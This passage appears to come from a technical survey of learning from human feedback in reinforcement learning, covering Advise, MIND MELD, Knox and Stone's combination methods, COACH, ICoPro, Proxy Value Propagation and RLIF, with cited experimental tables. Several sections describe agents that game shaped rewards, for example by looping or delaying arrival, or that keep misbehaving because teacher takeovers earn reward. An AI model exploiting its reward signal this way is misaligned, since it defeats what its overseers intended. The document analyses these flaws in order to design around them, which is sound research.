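The agent also learns from the game's reward. To choose an action, it multiplies each action's probability from the marks by that action's probability from its own experience, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Marks from a teacher with C close to 0.5 therefore hardly change what the agent does.

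Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. The teacher was a program, so they could set how often it gave a mark and how often the mark was correct. In the table, 0 is the performance of the same agent without a teacher, and higher is better.

| Actions marked | Marks correct | Pac-Man | Frogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Half | 80% | 0.13 | 0.22 |
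| All | 55% | −0.01 | 0.02 |

(The original table's headings contradict each other for the last row, but the paper's text supports this reading.)

In these tests, nearly worthless marks thus did almost no harm, but Advise had the correct value of C. When the true value was 0.8 and Advise used 0.55, it learned little faster than an agent without a teacher. It learned faster with 1.0 than with the true value. Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can also lead to a worse policy, especially when marks are rare. At C = 1, a single wrong mark rules out the right action until the teacher contradicts that mark.

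Their experiments used a version of Advise that assumes each state has only one right action, so a good mark for one action also counts against the others. The odds between two actions are then

(C / (1 − C))^(difference between their values of D)

Suppose 100 teachers each give one good mark, 55 for passing an obstacle on the left and 45 for passing on the right. With C = 0.8, the odds in favour of the left are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. This does no harm if both routes are equally good, and even helps by keeping the agent to one side. But if the 45 know that the left lane is closed further on, the formula gives their warning almost no weight. Griffith and colleagues did not test such disagreements, because they added a small penalty to any extra optimal action so that only one remained.

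### Mistakes that repeat

The Advise formula assumes that the teacher knows the right action and that errors occur only between what the teacher means and what the agent receives. It also assumes that these errors are independent and that C is known and constant.

A biased teacher violates these assumptions. Suppose a teacher wrongly believes that braking in a bend is good and marks it good five times. With C = 0.8, each mark raises the probability that Advise gives braking, which reaches 99.9 per cent after the fifth. If the last four marks only repeat the judgment behind the first, they add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 80 per cent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015) that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

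The formula uses only D, so 52 good marks and 50 bad ones give the same 94 per cent as three good marks and one bad one. But a teacher with C = 0.8 should mark the action the same way about 82 times out of 102. An almost even split is a strong sign that C is wrong or that several teachers disagree, and the formula's result does not reflect this.

Using one C for several teachers also gives unreliable labels as much weight as reliable ones. Suppose an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time marks an action bad, and someone who is guessing marks it good twice. With C = 0.8 for everyone, the estimated chance that the action is right is 80 per cent. With a separate C for each teacher, the guesses have no effect and the estimate is 5 per cent.

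Some teachers also change their marks deliberately. A NeurIPS review of *Policy Shaping* gives the example of training a rat to pull a chain. The trainer first rewards the rat for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that the early marks still lead the agent to explore the right area, and that the agent can learn the final behaviour from the environment's reward.

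*Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2017) also relies on reward to correct poor advice. The agent gives less weight to the critique as training goes on, so it can eventually disregard advice that leads to low returns.

Counting marks becomes impractical when the agent rarely visits the same state twice. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz therefore train a neural network to generalize between states. Their method treats the correctness of an action as hidden and the teacher's marks as imperfect evidence of it.

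Cederborg and colleagues tested Advise with marks from 26 people, who watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The agents used C = 0.7 and also learned from the game's reward. For comparison, a program that knew one winning policy marked the same videos. The table shows the average score over 1,000 games of learning:

| Source of marks | First board | Second board |
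|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

People's marks helped more than the program's, probably because the program marked an action bad whenever its own policy would have done something else, even if the action was part of another way to win. Its marks were perfectly consistent but biased against good alternatives. People might approve of several strategies, though they don't always. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues found in *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* that 60 per cent of participants preferred to discourage exploration in a grid world where exploring was risky.

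### How well people label a robot's actions

Corrective actions are harder to give than good and bad marks, particularly when the teacher isn't controlling the robot. Laskey and colleagues asked ten students to teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first performed the task 20 times with a game controller. Starting from those demonstrations, they trained one policy with 40 more of their own and another with DAgger, by labelling 40 of the robot's attempts. To label an attempt, they watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to show how the robot should have moved, while an overlay showed the size of the movement.

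Policies trained by behavioural cloning succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and those trained by DAgger about 40 per cent. Laskey and colleagues proposed that DAgger did worse because people struggle to label actions after the fact and because the robot's mistakes lead to states where the right action is harder to learn.

To test the first explanation, they had five of the participants perform the task and then try to reproduce their own movements with the labelling tool. The correlation between the original and reproduced movements was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. This suggests that many of the labels did not show what the person would have done, though some of the mismatch may come from using a mouse instead of a controller. Correlation also doesn't detect consistent errors of scale, since someone who always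 moved the arm exactly twice as far with the mouse would still score 1.

The second explanation probably matters too. When Laskey and colleagues tested the policies on labels held back from training, the average error in extending the arm was 3.4 millimetres for DAgger and 2.1 for cloning. Poor labels would cause DAgger's larger error, but so would correct labels for complicated recoveries. The experiment changed both how people gave labels and which states they labelled, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed to the 20-point gap.

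Labelling during the run can also bias the labels. Kelly and colleagues point out that pilots often over-correct when they notice an automatic system reducing their control, and labels from people who share control with a learner may be over-corrections too.

### Learning a teacher's habits

If a teacher always over-steers by the same amount, a designer who knows the amount can subtract it from the labels. *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) estimates such habits for each person and corrects the labels before DAgger trains on them.

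The estimate requires some states where the right label is known. Schrum and colleagues prepared 16 recorded runs in a driving simulator, four of them for practice. A planning program given the obstacle positions found a path to the goal from each point, and a controller computed the steering needed to follow it. People watched the runs and turned a steering wheel to show how the car should have steered.

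From these labels, a neural network learns to predict

difference = right label − person's label

The network takes as input the sequence of the teacher's labels shortly before and after the moment being labeled, which can reveal a delay. It also takes a short list of numbers that represents the teacher's style. If a teacher tends to turn 50% farther than necessary and gives a label of 15 degrees, the network should predict a difference of −5 degrees, and the system stores 10 degrees.

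Seventy-six people provided labels to train the network. For each new teacher, the system keeps the network fixed and adjusts only the style numbers to fit that person's labels on the recorded runs. The teacher can then label a new task whose right answers are unknown.

In the main experiment, 42 new people each taught a car to reach a large orange ball without hitting anything. They trained it in three ways, in random order: by cloning, with DAgger and with corrected labels. Schrum and colleagues report that the correction improved these people's labels by 37.6 per cent. But the system had estimated each person's style from the same recorded runs, so performance on the new task of reaching the ball is better evidence. Cars trained with corrected labels reached the ball 2.1 times as often as those trained with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as cloned ones. After nine rounds, the chance that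 a car had reached the ball at least three times was above 80 per cent with corrected labels and below 50 per cent with either of the other methods. People also rated the workload lower with corrected labels than with DAgger, although they did the same job in both.

The benefit was larger for people whose labels came later. The correlation was 0.36, so delay accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in benefit between people.

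Even without the correction, DAgger did better than cloning here, and its cars finished about 12 per cent closer to the ball on average. Laskey's result was the opposite. One possible reason is that people here labelled with the same steering wheel they drove with, while Laskey's participants had to switch to a mouse.

MIND MELD depends on people having the same habits in the new task as in the recorded runs. In the MIND MELD study, the new task was similar to those runs, and most participants were students. The earlier *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) tested the correction on simulated teachers who over-steered, under-steered, or reacted too early or too late. The correction improved their labels by 61 per cent on the training tasks and 55 per cent on new ones, but these teachers' habits never changed.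 A person may over-steer only when nervous, or gradually improve with practice, and Schrum and colleagues expect people's styles to change over longer periods.

The method also can't remove slips, because they follow no pattern the network could learn, so it still needs enough labels to average them out. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) instead proposes that the robot learn how a person teaches and then show them how to give better demonstrations. This might also help with tasks unlike the ones used to estimate the person's habits.

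## What experiments show when the same feedback is read both ways

Many experiments on critique change both the kind of feedback and the learning method at once. A cleaner test of the two readings gives several agents the same marks and changes only how the agents use them. Knox and Stone (2010) ran such a test in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, using marks that people had originally given to TAMER agents.

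### Eight ways to use one set of marks

The task was Mountain Car, where the car has to rock back and forth to gain speed and the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until the car reaches the top. Nineteen people had trained TAMER agents on this task, producing 19 models of a trainer's marks, written Ĥ(s, a). Knox and Stone took the best model and one that performed near the middle. They gave these to new agents, which also learned from the task's own reward with SARSA(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates Q.

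They tried eight ways of combining the two sources. Four of them worked well enough for a follow-up study:

- Reward shaping adds β·Ĥ(s, a) to the reward at every step. The agent maximizes the discounted sum, so this is the reward reading.
- Action biasing adds β·Ĥ(s, a) to Q(s, a), but only while the agent is choosing an action. The predicted marks never enter its estimates of return, so this is close to the label reading.
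- Control sharing takes the action that Ĥ rates highest with probability β, and otherwise lets the agent choose for itself. This also uses the marks only to choose actions.
- Q augmentation adds β·Ĥ(s, a) to Q both when the agent chooses an action and when it updates Q, so it does some of each.

The weight β sets how much the feedback counts. In the 2010 experiments, β shrank by 2 per cent after every episode, except in Q augmentation, where it stayed fixed.

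Suppose an agent with action biasing estimates a return of −100 for accelerating forwards and −102 for backwards, while Ĥ is −1 and +1 for these actions. Adding Ĥ weighted by β = 10 gives totals of −110 and −92, so the agent goes backwards. If its return estimates never changed, it would keep going backwards for 114 episodes, until β fell below 1. But the estimates change because the agent learns the true return of going backwards by trying it.

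With reward shaping, the same weight changes the agent's objective. If Ĥ is 0.5 for an approved step, that step earns −1 + 5 = +4, so the agent can earn more reward by delaying its arrival at the top, as with the loop in the corridor. Here, though, the weight shrinks, and the step's total reward would become negative again after about 80 episodes.

Knox and Stone ran each method at least 30 times for 500 episodes. Action biasing collected the most reward with both models, and control sharing came second. With the best trainer's model, only these two methods collected more reward over the whole run than an agent that simply followed the model. Reward shaping still collected more reward than SARSA(λ) alone with both models.

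The results also depended on the starting values of Q. If all estimates start at 0 in a task where every return is negative, trying an action can only lower its estimate. When the agent tries the action the trainer favours, that action's estimate might drop to −20, while the actions the trainer would reject stay at 0. Almost every method therefore did better when the estimates started at about −120, roughly the return of a decent policy. When they started at 0, only reward shaping consistently ended up performing better than SARSA(λ) alone.

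Another of the eight methods used Ĥ to rate states instead of actions. Each state's rating was the highest mark Ĥ predicted for any action there, and the agent was rewarded for moving to a better-rated state. This method had the least influence of the eight. Knox and Stone infer that people's marks mostly compare the actions available in one state and say little about which states are better. That favours reading the marks as labels, but they add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about states. The same doubt applies to the whole comparison, because the trainers had taught an agent that never summed their marks. They might have marked differently if they had watched a reward-maximizing agent go round in circles.

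### How much the weight matters

In their follow-up, Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, repeated the four successful methods on Mountain Car and added cart pole, where the agent earns +1 for every step that it keeps a pole upright. One of the two researchers trained the cart-pole model. The table compares each method, at its best β, with SARSA(λ) alone and with an agent that only followed Ĥ:

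| Method | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Beat both, at the end and over the whole run | Beat both, at the end and over the whole run |
| Control sharing | Beat both, at the end and over the whole run | Beat both, at the end and over the whole run |
| Q augmentation | Beat SARSA(λ) on both measures and Ĥ at the end | Beat both on both measures, but did significantly worse than the two methods above |
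| Reward shaping | Beat SARSA(λ) on both measures and Ĥ at the end | No significant difference from SARSA(λ) |

A designer usually can't try many values of the weight β before training starts, so Knox and Stone also looked at each method's performance with its worst β, the range of β that helped, and whether the same β worked on both tasks. The ranking was the same. Action biasing and control sharing did best, with no clear winner between them, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

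They attribute this to where the feedback enters the learning process. Reward shaping, which is often recommended for guiding exploration, does so only indirectly, by altering the reward the agent learns from. Action biasing guides exploration directly and leaves the agent to learn accurate values from its experience. Q augmentation does both, and its results fell between those of the other two.

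Even the better methods need a suitable weight, and the scale of that weight differs between methods. In control sharing, β is a probability, so the agent always follows Ĥ when β is 1 or more. In action biasing, β has to be large enough to outweigh differences in Q. In a further experiment, Knox and Stone chose maximum weights near the top of each method's useful range. On the two tasks, these were 100 and 200 for action biasing, and 2 and 1 for control sharing.

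In that experiment, the trainer could step in while the agent was already learning from reward. The system raised β in states similar to those where the trainer had recently given feedback and lowered it elsewhere. With a maximum of 100, β might be 90 in a state close to recent feedback and 5 in a distant one. Both methods did better than SARSA(λ), and even the weakest result on cart pole was almost twice SARSA(λ)'s reward. But each condition had only three runs, which Knox and Stone say is too few to show statistical significance, and one of the researchers was the trainer in all of them.

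### Rare and unreliable marks

Unlike a fixed β, Advise accounts for the trainer's reliability by using an estimate of their consistency. Griffith and colleagues also compared Advise with leading methods of the time on their small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They highlight conditions in which Advise did better, and report that it performed well with infrequent and inconsistent feedback.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the Advise paper, objected that the method doesn't really avoid values, because it turns the labels into a number by counting them. TAMER and action biasing also turn marks into numbers. But loops come from adding up the marks over future steps, which none of these three methods does.

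How far the ranking extends beyond such tasks is less clear. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, list grid worlds and a reduced Pac-Man as the usual test tasks in research on human-computer interaction. Grid worlds are popular because experiments run quickly and users need no special knowledge. In a small task, an agent can correct bad guidance by trying most of the alternatives, which would take far longer in a large one. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi call for more research on which part of a learning algorithm is least sensitive to poor feedback.

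### What teachers expect a learner to do

The teacher may not have intended the reading that works better for the agent. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* by asking people to train virtual animals. They compared a reward-maximizing model of what a teacher expects, which corresponds to the reward reading, with an action-feedback model, which corresponds to the label reading.

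The models predict different feedback for steps that undo progress. A teacher who expects the learner to maximize reward should avoid creating loops that earn net positive reward, while a teacher who is commenting on actions can praise every correct step.

The profitable loops that 36 of 39 dog trainers created fit the second pattern, but the trainers may have meant to give rewards in the ordinary sense and failed to notice the loops. This is especially likely when people mark isolated actions, because they never see how a learner responds to their marks. The 2015 study therefore included one experiment with isolated actions and another in which the learner changed over time, so that teachers could watch and adjust. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reports that the results of both supported the action-feedback model.

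People seem to treat punishment similarly when they receive it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same message. If punishment worked only as an incentive, the harmless one should have little effect. However, this finding is about what people expect, and they might behave differently when actually punished.

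### "Better than you usually do"

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that a teacher's mark for an action depends on what the agent usually does, contrary to what TAMER and Advise assume. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this, and showed examples. Bad dogs cut across the green squares, alright dogs took a long way round, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

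After every step, the person moved a slider between −50 and 50 to punish or reward the dog. The dog behaved as described for two episodes. In the third, every dog took the long way round, so all the participants marked the same first step:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean mark | Median mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers of a badly behaved dog praised the same step that the other trainers punished. The first two means differ by 28 points, or about 1.2 standard deviations, which is a large effect, although MacGlashan and colleagues don't state how many people took part.

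The results only partly fit the "better than usual" reading. If the marks measured change alone, the alright dog should have received about 0, since it did what it had always done, and the good dog should have received the lowest mark. Instead, the alright dog's mean was the lowest, though not significantly different from the good dog's. Perhaps most people punished the detour because it was wrong, consistent with the label reading, but made an exception for a dog that was improving.

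MacGlashan and colleagues propose that the marks approximate the advantage of an action:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent can expect from its current policy. Suppose three routes are worth 2, 5 and 10. While the agent almost always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 2 = +3, so the teacher praises it. Once the agent almost always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 10 = −5, and the teacher would call it bad. Praise for the best route also fades, because its advantage falls from 8 at first to 4 when the agent takes it half the time and the worst route otherwise, and to 0 when the agent always takes it.

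A stored "good" mark becomes misleading as the agent improves. Suppose the agent's memory contains six early "good" marks for the middle route and two later ones for the best route. Training on these as labels with the log loss gives the middle route a probability of 75 per cent, so the average value is 6.25 instead of 10. Treating the marks as rewards can be just as harmful. The middle route still has its old +3 while the latest mark for the best route is close to 0, so an agent that maximizes these numbers goes back to the middle route.

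The simplest solution is to use each mark once, straight away. MacGlashan and colleagues do this in Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. (They shorten the name to COACH, but it is not the COACH that learns from directional corrections.) After a mark f, the algorithm changes the policy's weights in proportion to

f × the gradient of log π(a | s)

so a positive mark makes the action more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. If the marks equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum of the expected return. As in TAMER, the agent doesn't sum the marks. In that respect they work like labels, but each label is valid only for the policy that the teacher was watching.

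Discarding marks is wasteful when teachers give few of them. An agent could instead store each action's probability when it takes the action, as Deep COACH does, and multiply the mark by the ratio of the current probability to the stored one. If the probability was 0.5 then and is 0.02 now, the mark counts for 4 per cent of its original value. This weakens outdated praise but doesn't turn it into the criticism the teacher would give today.

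MacGlashan and colleagues also tested their algorithm on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, but it tended to forget earlier lessons and failed on the two that combined several skills.

In one test, praise made TAMER abandon the correct action. The trainer first rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after a single reward it drove forward. TAMER learns to predict the size of the reward. If it predicts 5 for staying and 3 for driving, a reward of +1 lowers the first prediction, possibly below the second. Under MacGlashan's algorithm, any positive reward strengthens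 the action. These robot tests were demonstrations with an expert trainer, so they don't show how often ordinary users would run into the problem.

### Critique against action advice

The name of an action keeps the same meaning as the agent improves. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) compared naming actions with critiquing them in a study of 24 people, none of them experts in machine learning. Krening and Feigh (2019) later published a peer-reviewed version under the same title. Each participant trained two agents to find an injured person in a small maze and take them to the exit while avoiding radiation. One agent learned from spoken critique, such as "good job" or "that is a bad idea", using Griffith's policy shaping. The other received directions ("up", "down", "left" or "right"). Both agents also learned from the game's reward.

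Participants rated the agent that took directions as less frustrating, more intelligent, faster to respond, clearer in how it used their input and better at the task. All five differences were statistically significant. That agent also took less time to train, needed fewer steps per episode and earned more reward, although people gave both agents about the same amount of input.

The gap was wider with simulated teachers. Krening turned the same advice into critique by marking an action good if it matched the advised direction and bad otherwise. The agent given directions learned faster with input on 20 per cent of steps than the agent given critique did with input on 98 per cent.

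Part of this gap comes from the amount of information. If exactly one of four directions is right and the agent picks at random, a right-or-wrong mark provides about 0.8 bits on average and a named direction provides 2. But the agents also used their input differently. The one that took directions followed them immediately, could keep going the same way for several steps, and repeated the advice whenever it returned to the same state. Policy shaping only changed the probabilities of actions. The spoken critique was also classified as positive or negative by software trained on film reviews, which may have made mistakes. The study therefore shows that people preferred one complete system to another, but it can't separate the effect of naming an action from that of immediate obedience.

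Carrying on in the same direction also caused problems when the teachers were simulated. With advice on only 20 per cent of steps, an agent that followed each piece of advice for five steps started well but later did worse than one that followed it for one step. The five-step agent kept walking into walls because it had stored the old direction for states next to them and the teacher rarely corrected it. Krening expects that a person would notice and step in.

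The route that earns the most reward can also differ from the one the teacher wants. With two commands, "down" and then "right", the agent completed the task in 10 steps for a reward of 102, but it passed directly beside the radiation. With four commands, it stayed further away and needed 12 steps, for a reward of 100. An agent that uses advice only to speed up its learning may eventually switch to the shorter route. Krening's agent always follows stored advice, so it keeps to the longer route until the teacher changes that advice. The longer route is slightly worse by the task's reward, the measure Knox and Stone used for their agents, but it is what a teacher worried about radiation had asked for.

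## Combining corrections with a reward signal

Krening's agent can't overrule bad advice, whereas an agent that weighs advice against a reward can. But that agent might overrule good advice too, because designers rarely manage to specify exactly what they want and usually write a proxy reward that only approximates it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) expected the corrections and the proxy reward to be wrong in different states, so that each could correct the other.

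ICoPro (Iterative learning from Corrective actions and Proxy rewards) works in rounds. In most of the Atari tests, the agent played for 5,000 steps per round and then showed the teacher 25-step excerpts. The teacher could name a better action for one state in each excerpt, or skip the excerpt if every action in it was good. The agent then trained in two phases and played again.

### The margin loss

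The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a correction has to change the Q-values. For a state s with corrective action a*, the margin loss is

max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a*)

where l(a) is 0 for the corrective action and a fixed margin for every other action. Jiang and colleagues set the margin to 0.05.

Suppose the corrective action has a Q-value of 0.40, the action the agent chose has 0.50 and a third has 0.38. The terms in the maximum are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.43, so the loss is 0.15. Training lowers the value of the chosen action and raises that of the corrective one. If both move by the same amount, the loss reaches zero when the chosen action is at 0.425 and the corrective one is at 0.475. After that the label has no effect, whereas the log loss used in behaviour cloning would keep widening the gap.

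This loss suits an agent that also learns from reward because it depends only on differences between Q-values. The values in a state can all be near 0.5 or all near 50, so they can still estimate returns. But unlike AggreVaTe's costs, the margin is not measured. The loss requires a gap of at least 0.05 for every mistake, so if the corrective action is only 0.01 better, the label pushes the gap up to 0.05 while the reward pushes it toward 0.01.

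### From labelled states to the rest

The first training phase, finetuning, uses only the labels. The agent trains on all the corrective actions collected so far until its preferred action matches 98 per cent of them.

The second phase, propagation, adds the proxy reward r. The agent trains Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q̄(s′, a′)

where Q̄ is a frozen copy of the Q-values from the end of finetuning. It also trains towards a second target that adds up the rewards over several steps, usually 20, before it uses Q̄.

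These updates carry the effect of a label back to earlier states. In the example, the highest Q-value in the labelled state fell from 0.50 to 0.475. If γ = 0.99 and moving into that state earns no reward, the target for the action that leads there falls from 0.495 to about 0.470. An alternative action worth 0.48 is now better, so the agent changes its choice in a state the teacher never labelled. The 20-step target carries the change back 20 steps at once, at about 82 per cent of its size. At first the change reflects only the margin, which the designer chose. When the agent follows the correction in later rounds, it learns how much proxy reward the corrective action earns.

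The agent keeps applying the margin loss during propagation, so that training on the reward doesn't erase what it learned from the labels. It also applies the loss in unlabelled states, where it treats the action with the highest Q̄ value as if the teacher had named it. These pseudo-labels add no new information from the teacher, but they slow down both good and bad changes to the policy, so training on the reward can't quickly undo what the agent learned in finetuning.

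Judah's 2010 system tried different weights for its reward and label terms, while ICoPro weights the two losses equally throughout.

### Atari scores with one signal or both

The table shows average scores with the larger of two label sets. "Labels alone" is a version of HG-DAgger that Jiang and colleagues made by removing the propagation phase. "Proxy reward alone" is Rainbow, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm that they used as the base for ICoPro.

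| Game | Labels alone | Proxy reward alone | Both (ICoPro) | Simulated teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 13,259 | 19,414 | 23,344 | 26,866 |
| MsPacman | 3,052 | 1,774 | 3,188 | 3,540 |
| Alien | 2,067 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,909 |
| Frostbite | 3,207 | 2,766 | 4,818 | 5,648 |
| Battlezone | 16,573 | 17,058 | 20,030 | 24,485 |
| Seaquest | 790 | 707 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Boxing | 25 | 2 | 62 | 66 |

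The teacher labelled at most 1 per cent of the transitions. In Hero that meant 16,000 labels in 2 million steps.

Combining the reward with the labels scored higher than either alone in every game. The reward alone did better than the labels alone on Hero but worse on MsPacman. The combination's lead on MsPacman was only 136 points, well within the variation between runs. On Alien, a policy cloned from the labels that ICoPro had collected also scored 2,360. With a smaller set of 8,000 labels on Hero, ICoPro scored 17,863, below the score for proxy reward alone, though this gap is also smaller than the variation between runs.

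The finetuning phase mattered most on Hero, where removing it cut the score to 8,398. In the other six games, this lowered the score by less than a fifth. Without pseudo-labels, the agent scored 17,805 on Hero.

These results are weaker evidence about flawed rewards than they seem, because the simulated teacher was a Rainbow agent trained for longer on the same proxy reward. On Hero, it reached 26,866 points after 5 million steps, compared with 2 million steps for the agents in the table, so an agent can reach that score from the proxy reward with enough practice. The Atari tests show that labels can replace a lot of practice, but not that they can repair a bad reward.

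A driving simulation provides a better test. The teacher had learned from a detailed reward for speed, lane changes and avoiding crashes, while the learners got proxy rewards that left out some of these terms. The simplest proxy gave only a −1 for a crash. ICoPro performed about as well as the teacher with every proxy reward. Agents that learned from a proxy reward alone were unstable and often settled on poor driving.

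### A teacher who knows where to look

In every 25-step excerpt, the simulated teacher compared its own action with the agent's at each step and corrected the one where its Q-values for the two actions differed most. Those Q-values always identified the step that mattered most, which a person would have to work out by watching. A person would also have to watch more than the number of labels suggests. On Hero, the teacher reviewed 40 excerpts per round, or 1,000 of the 5,000 steps, to produce 40 labels.

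Jiang and colleagues tested unreliable teachers in the driving simulation, Boxing and Seaquest by replacing some of the corrective actions with random ones. ICoPro's performance held up when fewer than 25 per cent were random. With half of them random, the agent still did significantly better than a teacher who acted that randomly would. But even the random corrections went to the states where a correction mattered most, so the test simulated a teacher who always spots the worst mistake but sometimes gives the wrong correction.

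In a harder Atari test, less skilled teachers chose both the states and the actions. ICoPro handled this in most cases, but adding labels from such a teacher tended to make the agent worse. In contrast, adding labels with random errors mostly made the results less variable. So the proxy reward helped with both kinds of error but did not fully remove the bias of a poor teacher.

In the most realistic test, people gave 500 labels in each of two tasks. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, ICoPro scored 7.83, and a policy cloned from the same labels scored −11.26. In the driving simulation, people were told to teach fast driving without crashes, while the proxy reward only punished crashes. ICoPro's car averaged a speed of 29.0, close to the maximum of 30, and crashed in 22 per cent of episodes. The cloned policy averaged 27.9 and crashed in 41 per cent. Agents trained on the proxy reward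 alone never learned to drive as fast. In this task the two signals complemented each other, since the car learned speed and overtaking from people's labels and the penalty discouraged crashes.

### Fixed values for good and bad actions

Proxy Value Propagation, which first appeared in 2023, uses the machinery of reinforcement learning without a reward. The teacher watches and takes over when the agent does badly. At each step of a takeover, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, train the Q-value of the teacher's action towards +1 and that of the action the agent would have taken towards −1:

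(Q(s, teacher's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, agent's action) + 1)²

The agent also trains on every recorded step with the usual Q-learning update and a reward of zero, so Q(s, a) moves towards γ max Q(s′, a′). With γ = 0.9, an action that leads to a state where the teacher's action has a value of 1 gets a value of 0.9, and the action before that gets 0.81.

A simpler design would give the agent a reward of +1 for each step under the teacher's control. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the agent kept misbehaving, because every takeover earned it more reward. This is the same fault that made the agent in the corridor turn back from the door. With γ = 0.9, an endless takeover would have a return of 10, whereas a Q-value trained towards +1 stays near 1 however long the takeover lasts. Takeovers may still attract the agent somewhat, since states close to past takeovers get higher values than states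 far from any. A reward of −1 for the agent's rejected action isn't possible, because the agent never carried that action out and there is no next state from which to compute its return.

People taught agents to drive in two simulators, MetaDrive and CARLA. The table shows success rates in per cent. The agent trained on reward alone used TD3, a standard algorithm, for a million steps, while the others trained for about 24,000 to 51,000 steps.

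| Method | MetaDrive | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone (TD3) | 70 | 0 |
| HG-DAgger | 4.5 | 47 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 46.5 | 60 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 85.7 | 73 |
| The same, with the simulator's reward added | 75.5 | 47 |
| The same, without spreading values to other steps | 22 | not tested |

Spreading the values made a large difference in MetaDrive. Adding the reward lowered the success rate in both simulators, although these variants seem to have had only one run each. Peng and colleagues suggest that the simulator's reward may not match what people want.

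The difference in scale between labels and returns may be another reason. Suppose the agent can expect a return of 15 from some state. The reward trains the Q-values of other actions towards 15, while the label holds the teacher's action at 1, so the agent avoids the action the teacher recommended. A margin loss would instead train the Q-value of that action to be at least 0.05 above the others. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low Atari scores of their adaptation of the method to the fixed values. Adding the proxy reward raised the adaptation's scores in five of the seven games and lowered them in two. The adaptation scored far below ICoPro in most of the games.

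Proxy Value Propagation also depends on a good teacher. Peng and colleagues assume that the teacher always demonstrates desirable actions, and they report that poor demonstrations harm learning.

### Learning from the moment of the takeover

A person can often tell that something is going wrong without knowing the best response. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. Imitating the driver would teach the car to brake hard instead of avoiding the situation. Their method, Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback, therefore gives a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. The teacher's actions enter the data as experience, but the policy doesn't have to imitate them.

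This treats interventions as rewards, because the agent adds up the penalties over time. With γ = 0.9, an action that leads to a penalty three steps later has a value of about −0.73, and one that leads to no interventions has a value of 0. The agent can't accumulate reward by repeating a loop of actions, since no reward is positive. However, an agent that stands still also gets 0 unless the teacher intervenes when it does nothing.

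Luo and colleagues used simulated teachers of different skill to train a robot hand to turn a pen and simulated figures to walk and hop. A score of 100 equals the performance of a good reference policy. In the third column, the teacher intervened when a separate value function showed that the agent's action was clearly worse than the teacher's. In the fourth, it intervened at random.

| Task | Teacher's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
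|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

With poor teachers, RLIF scored far higher than HG-DAgger and DAgger, and it learned to walk and hop well even from teachers who could do neither. With the best walking teacher and random interventions, however, HG-DAgger scored 113, slightly more than RLIF.

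The unskilled teachers chose poor actions, but the value function that timed their interventions could be much better than their own policy, and the agent learned from that timing. Results got worse when the value function was less accurate. ICoPro's simulated teacher had a similar advantage in choosing which states to correct.

The theory behind RLIF makes the same distinction. Under their assumptions, the learner's shortfall from the best possible return is at most

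the smaller of two shortfalls + δε/(1 − γ)

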